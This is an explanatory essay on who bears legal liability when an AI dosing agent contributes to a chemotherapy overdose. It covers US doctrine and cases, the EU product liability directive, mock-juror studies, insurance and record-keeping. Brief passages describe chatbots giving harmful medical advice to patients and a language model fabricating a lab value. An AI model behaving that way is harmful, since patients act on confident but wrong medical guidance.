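Etkin and Joralemon think the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect developers whose software advises clinicians, though they note doubts about whether a doctor can judge a system whose reasoning she cannot follow. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* is more critical, arguing that the doctrine assumes a doctor can interpret a product's risks for her patient, when a developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect a fluent but fabricated chain of evidence. For carboplatin, who is responsible may depend on the type of error. An oncologist can check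 the Calvert formula herself, but she cannot easily find out whether the agent searched the laboratory table or only the clinic letters.

When a patient asks a chatbot for advice, no doctor acts as an intermediary, so the learned intermediary doctrine does not protect the chatbot's developer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product for a design-defect claim, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal. Gillespie, in *Don't Blame AI for Your Own Medical Problems*, describes a pending suit by a Florida man who blames ChatGPT's advice for a near-fatal blood clot.

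Cases about AI in hospitals have not progressed much further. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* covers a dispute over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery with added AI features. Two patients who had strokes allege that the system misled their surgeons. The owner of Acclarent, which makes TruDi, denies this. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's attempt to withhold parts of its documents from the other side. The court did not decide whether the system caused any injury, but the ruling shows that a developer's internal records can become evidence.

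Recent statutes have not settled the matter either. Colorado's AI Act, which, when Etkin and Joralemon wrote, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, requires organisations that use AI in important healthcare decisions to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The Act might help a patient who got the wrong dose because the software works badly for older women, but not one who got it because the agent used an old blood result.

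### The new European product rules

Patients in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against developers under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. (Law firm summaries that give "after 9 December" are a day out, because the corrected text reads "after 8 December".) Liability is strict, so the patient must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness.

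Software counts as a product, even if the hospital uses it through the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) points out that software for businesses sits largely outside the rules, because only individuals can claim. Dosing software is an exception in practice, because an injured patient can claim even though the hospital bought the software. A hospital that builds its own agent may itself be a manufacturer.

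Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, add that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Developers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. A developer therefore could not rely on small print telling clinicians to verify every input, because people predictably trust a dose on a screen. A clinician's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although national law may let the developer recover some of the money from the hospital.

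The rules on evidence may matter most for AI. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, and if the developer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. Developers can rebut these presumptions, and in a carboplatin case they would probably argue that low platelets are a common side effect of the correct dose.

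Developers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would be hard to argue for outdated creatinine results, which are a familiar problem. A developer that still controls its software cannot escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the first sale.

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, so two patients with identical injuries could have different rights, depending on when their hospitals' software went on sale. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules. Replacing an agent's language model might qualify. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted a national law to implement the new directive, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published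 a draft by 4 December. Patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for its national law, because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

Negligence claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on national law. A separate AI Liability Directive would have set some common rules, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In the UK, the Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes treating AI systems as products under strict liability. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027.

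### Model suppliers and contracts

In the EU, the company that trained the underlying language model can be liable for a defective component, alongside the developer that built the dosing agent. The company would have a good defence in the invented case, because the model calculated 400 mg correctly from the creatinine value that the developer's search tool supplied. The defence would be weaker if the model had made up a creatinine result. The directive exempts free, open-source models supplied outside any commercial activity, but a developer that builds one into its product is liable for the model's defects.

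Contracts can move costs between companies. If a court orders a hospital to pay $500,000 but the contract caps the developer's contribution at the $50,000 annual fee, the hospital bears at least $450,000, even if the agent's design caused most of the problem. An indemnity clause can go further and make the hospital reimburse the developer for what it has to pay. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen warns in Antena 3's *Stabilirea responsabilităţii în erorile medicale poate deveni mai dificilă* that such terms, and defendants who blame one another, could make it harder for patients to sue.

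EU law bars developers from using a contract to limit what they owe the injured person. A hospital should still check the contract for liability caps and indemnities before signing, and make sure that it will have access to the agent's logs and be told promptly about known errors.

### What mock jurors think

Two experiments closely resemble the invented patient's case. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital used AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment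 in the United States and Germany.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

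(The later paper prints 60.07 for one of the German physicians' averages. Its other statistics fit 6.07.)

In 2020, physicians who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice got lower ratings than those who followed the AI to a dose five times as large. The difference was small, and in 2023 it was no longer statistically significant. The drop in ratings for rejecting standard advice persisted in all four groups, but among Americans it shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Differences between the survey panels may explain part of the change, or people may have become less impressed by AI.

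These ratings differ from verdicts because the participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded almost half of their American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. The scenario told participants which dose was standard, but in a trial over the invented patient's 400 mg, the two sides would argue about whether that dose was standard, because it came from the standard formula but the wrong blood result.

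Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, some of whom gave verdicts in a case against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. They sided with the patient just over 56% of the time when the case did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had missed the bleeding too, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The 50% figure fell to about a third among participants who learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

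Jurors' judgments can also depend on whether a clinician assesses the case before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 study of 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist had failed in her duty when she read a scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. A pharmacist who records her own dose calculation before seeing the AI's might also be blamed less, though nobody seems to have tested this.

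### Four versions of the invented case

Suppose first that the oncologist signs for 400 mg although the screen shows that the creatinine result is three weeks old. She probably breached her duty, because the date gave her a reason to look for a newer result. Similar reasoning applies to the pharmacist, and if the hospital employs them, it would have to pay for either one's negligence. Jurors might be more sympathetic to the oncologist because she agreed with the AI, but that doesn't make the old result adequate. An EU patient could also sue the developer, since people can reasonably expect dosing software to find that morning's blood test.

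In another version, the agent finds both results and recommends 302 mg, but the oncologist overrides it and orders 400 mg from her own earlier calculation. The developer has a strong defence because its product worked, while the oncologist's is weak. The radiology experiments suggest that a correct warning on file would count heavily against her. Her defence would be much stronger if she had ordered 400 mg because a tracer test that morning had put the patient's kidney function at 55 mL/min. An override is not negligent in itself, so the record needs to include her reason for it.

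If the screen shows "creatinine 0.9 mg/dL" without a date, the people who designed the display and those at the hospital who approved it bear more of the moral responsibility. A court might still find that a careful oncologist would have opened the laboratory table, especially if that took one click. Blaming the oncologist would be much less reasonable if the software had replaced the table in her normal workflow, or if she had two minutes for each order.

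Finally, suppose the agent displays 94% confidence, but the developer's tests had shown that recommendations with such scores were right only 60% of the time in patients with changing kidney function, and the developer told nobody. The learned intermediary doctrine should not help the developer, because it protects only those that warn doctors adequately. In the EU, the developer could not claim that the defect was undiscoverable, because its tests had found it. American courts can also award punitive damages for knowing concealment. Causation would still be difficult to prove, because the patient would have to show that a displayed score of 60% would have made the oncologist or the pharmacist recheck the recommendation.

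### Should the clinician carry final responsibility?

There are good reasons to leave final responsibility with the oncologist. The patient knows whom to ask, a licensing body knows whose conduct to examine, and a court can often judge the decision without having to work out how a language model works. The oncologist can also weigh information the software may lack, such as how much toxicity the patient would accept for a better chance of remission. If no one person had to answer for the dose, each person involved might assume that someone else had checked it.

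But signing an order does not give the oncologist the time or information to find every error. Arab 48's *بريطانيا* (2026) reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which represents British doctors accused of malpractice, that doctors could end up paying for mistakes in other people's software. In one of its examples, an AI recommendation wrongly raises a dose of the blood thinner warfarin and causes severe bleeding. The hospital decides how many orders a pharmacist has to check in a day, and the developer decides what appears on the screen. If neither has to pay for the resulting errors, both have less reason to prevent them.

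Holding clinicians fully responsible can also make them defer to AI more. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both radiology studies, says the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong discourage radiologists from disagreeing. Patients then have follow-up tests they may not need. Similarly, an oncologist who fears a lawsuit could accept a wrong dose recommended by AI because it is easier to defend than her own.

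Separating accountability from liability resolves much of the disagreement. One oncologist can be accountable for explaining the whole decision, and liable if she ignored something a careful colleague would have noticed in the time available. The hospital and the developer can pay for harm caused by hidden dates and false scores. Pan and colleagues' rule that a physician must confirm every chemotherapy dose determines who makes the decision but leaves open who pays for harm, so it is compatible with this arrangement.

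### Shared liability, no-fault schemes and insurance

Sharing liability protects the patient only if the rules cover a defendant who can't pay. Suppose a court awards €400,000 and finds the hospital 60% responsible and the developer 40%, but the developer is bankrupt. The patient gets €240,000 if each pays only its own share, but she can collect the full amount from the hospital if the two are jointly liable. The EU directive allows joint liability between companies that are liable for the same defective product, while national law decides whether a negligent hospital is jointly liable with them.

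Fixed shares of liability would be easy to apply but often unfair. The developer deserves most of the blame for a hidden date, for example, but none for an oncologist's unjustified override. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a 2026 article on Singapore, advises against a standard split for this reason. Deciding the shares case by case is fairer, but it takes longer and gives every defendant a reason to blame the others.

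No-fault compensation avoids the argument about blame. New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for injuries from medical treatment whether or not anyone was careless, and patients it covers generally cannot sue for compensation. However, it excludes ordinary consequences of treatment, such as low blood counts after chemotherapy. The invented patient would also still have to show that the extra 98 mg affected the outcome. A developer's test results might stay hidden too, unless the scheme had the power to demand them. The EU directive lets countries use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when there is no liable company or none that can pay.

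Insurance spreads the cost, and insurers can demand safer practice, for example by refusing to cover dosing software that hides the dates of blood results. But AI errors are harder to insure than human ones. If 1,000 oncologists each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, their insurer can expect about 10 claims and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same agent, there could be no claims for years and then hundreds at once after a faulty update. Insurers also have few past cases to base prices on.

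### Records and disclosure

Each of these systems depends on knowing what happened. An investigator would need the following records for the invented patient.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every creatinine result, with the time the laboratory released it | Whether the 1.4 was available when the oncologist signed |
| The agent's searches, the documents it found and the values it sent to the calculator | Whether it missed the 1.4 or found it and used the 0.9 |
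| Versions of the model, software, settings and guideline | Whether the hospital was using what the developer had tested |
| The screen as each clinician saw it, including the confidence score | Whether the date was visible |
| Each person's actions, times and reasons | Who checked the inputs, and why anyone changed the dose |
| The developer's calibration tests and error reports from other hospitals | What the developer knew |

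The hospital has to save these records when the recommendation is made. Asking the agent the same question a year later proves little, because a language model can answer differently each time and the developer may have replaced the model. An explanation the model writes afterwards is not a record of what it did. Etkin and Joralemon advise clinicians to document why they accept or reject a software recommendation. A short note such as "creatinine 1.4 today, dose recalculated" would often be enough.

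A party can also lose a case because records are missing. Berz argues that English courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve information under its control. Under the EU directive, a court presumes a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. Patients generally have up to ten years after a product goes on the market to start a claim, and 25 if the injury was slow to appear, so deleting logs after a year would be risky. However, a manager could use detailed logs to discipline a pharmacist for working slowly.

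In English law, according to Berz, patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their treatment. If the system is known to work less well for people like them, doctors may have to disclose that as a material risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Oncology* (Froicu, Creangă-Murariu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of AI in cancer treatment decisions and found that accountability was unclear and that patients did not fully understand AI's role. A doctor could tell the invented patient that software helped to calculate her dose and that a pharmacist checked it against that morning's blood test, but her agreement would not excuse a careless check.

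Clinicians should also ask whether she has taken advice from a chatbot herself. If one had suggested ibuprofen for her aches and she had taken it, the drug could explain the rise in creatinine, because it can impair the kidneys. Etkin and Joralemon argue that failing to ask could eventually count as negligence.

After an overdose, the hospital should tell the patient that it happened and that AI was involved. Otherwise she may never learn that she has a claim against the developer. Hiding the overdose or the AI's role would not necessarily protect the developer, because the EU's three-year limit on starting a claim begins only when the patient knows, or should know, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible.
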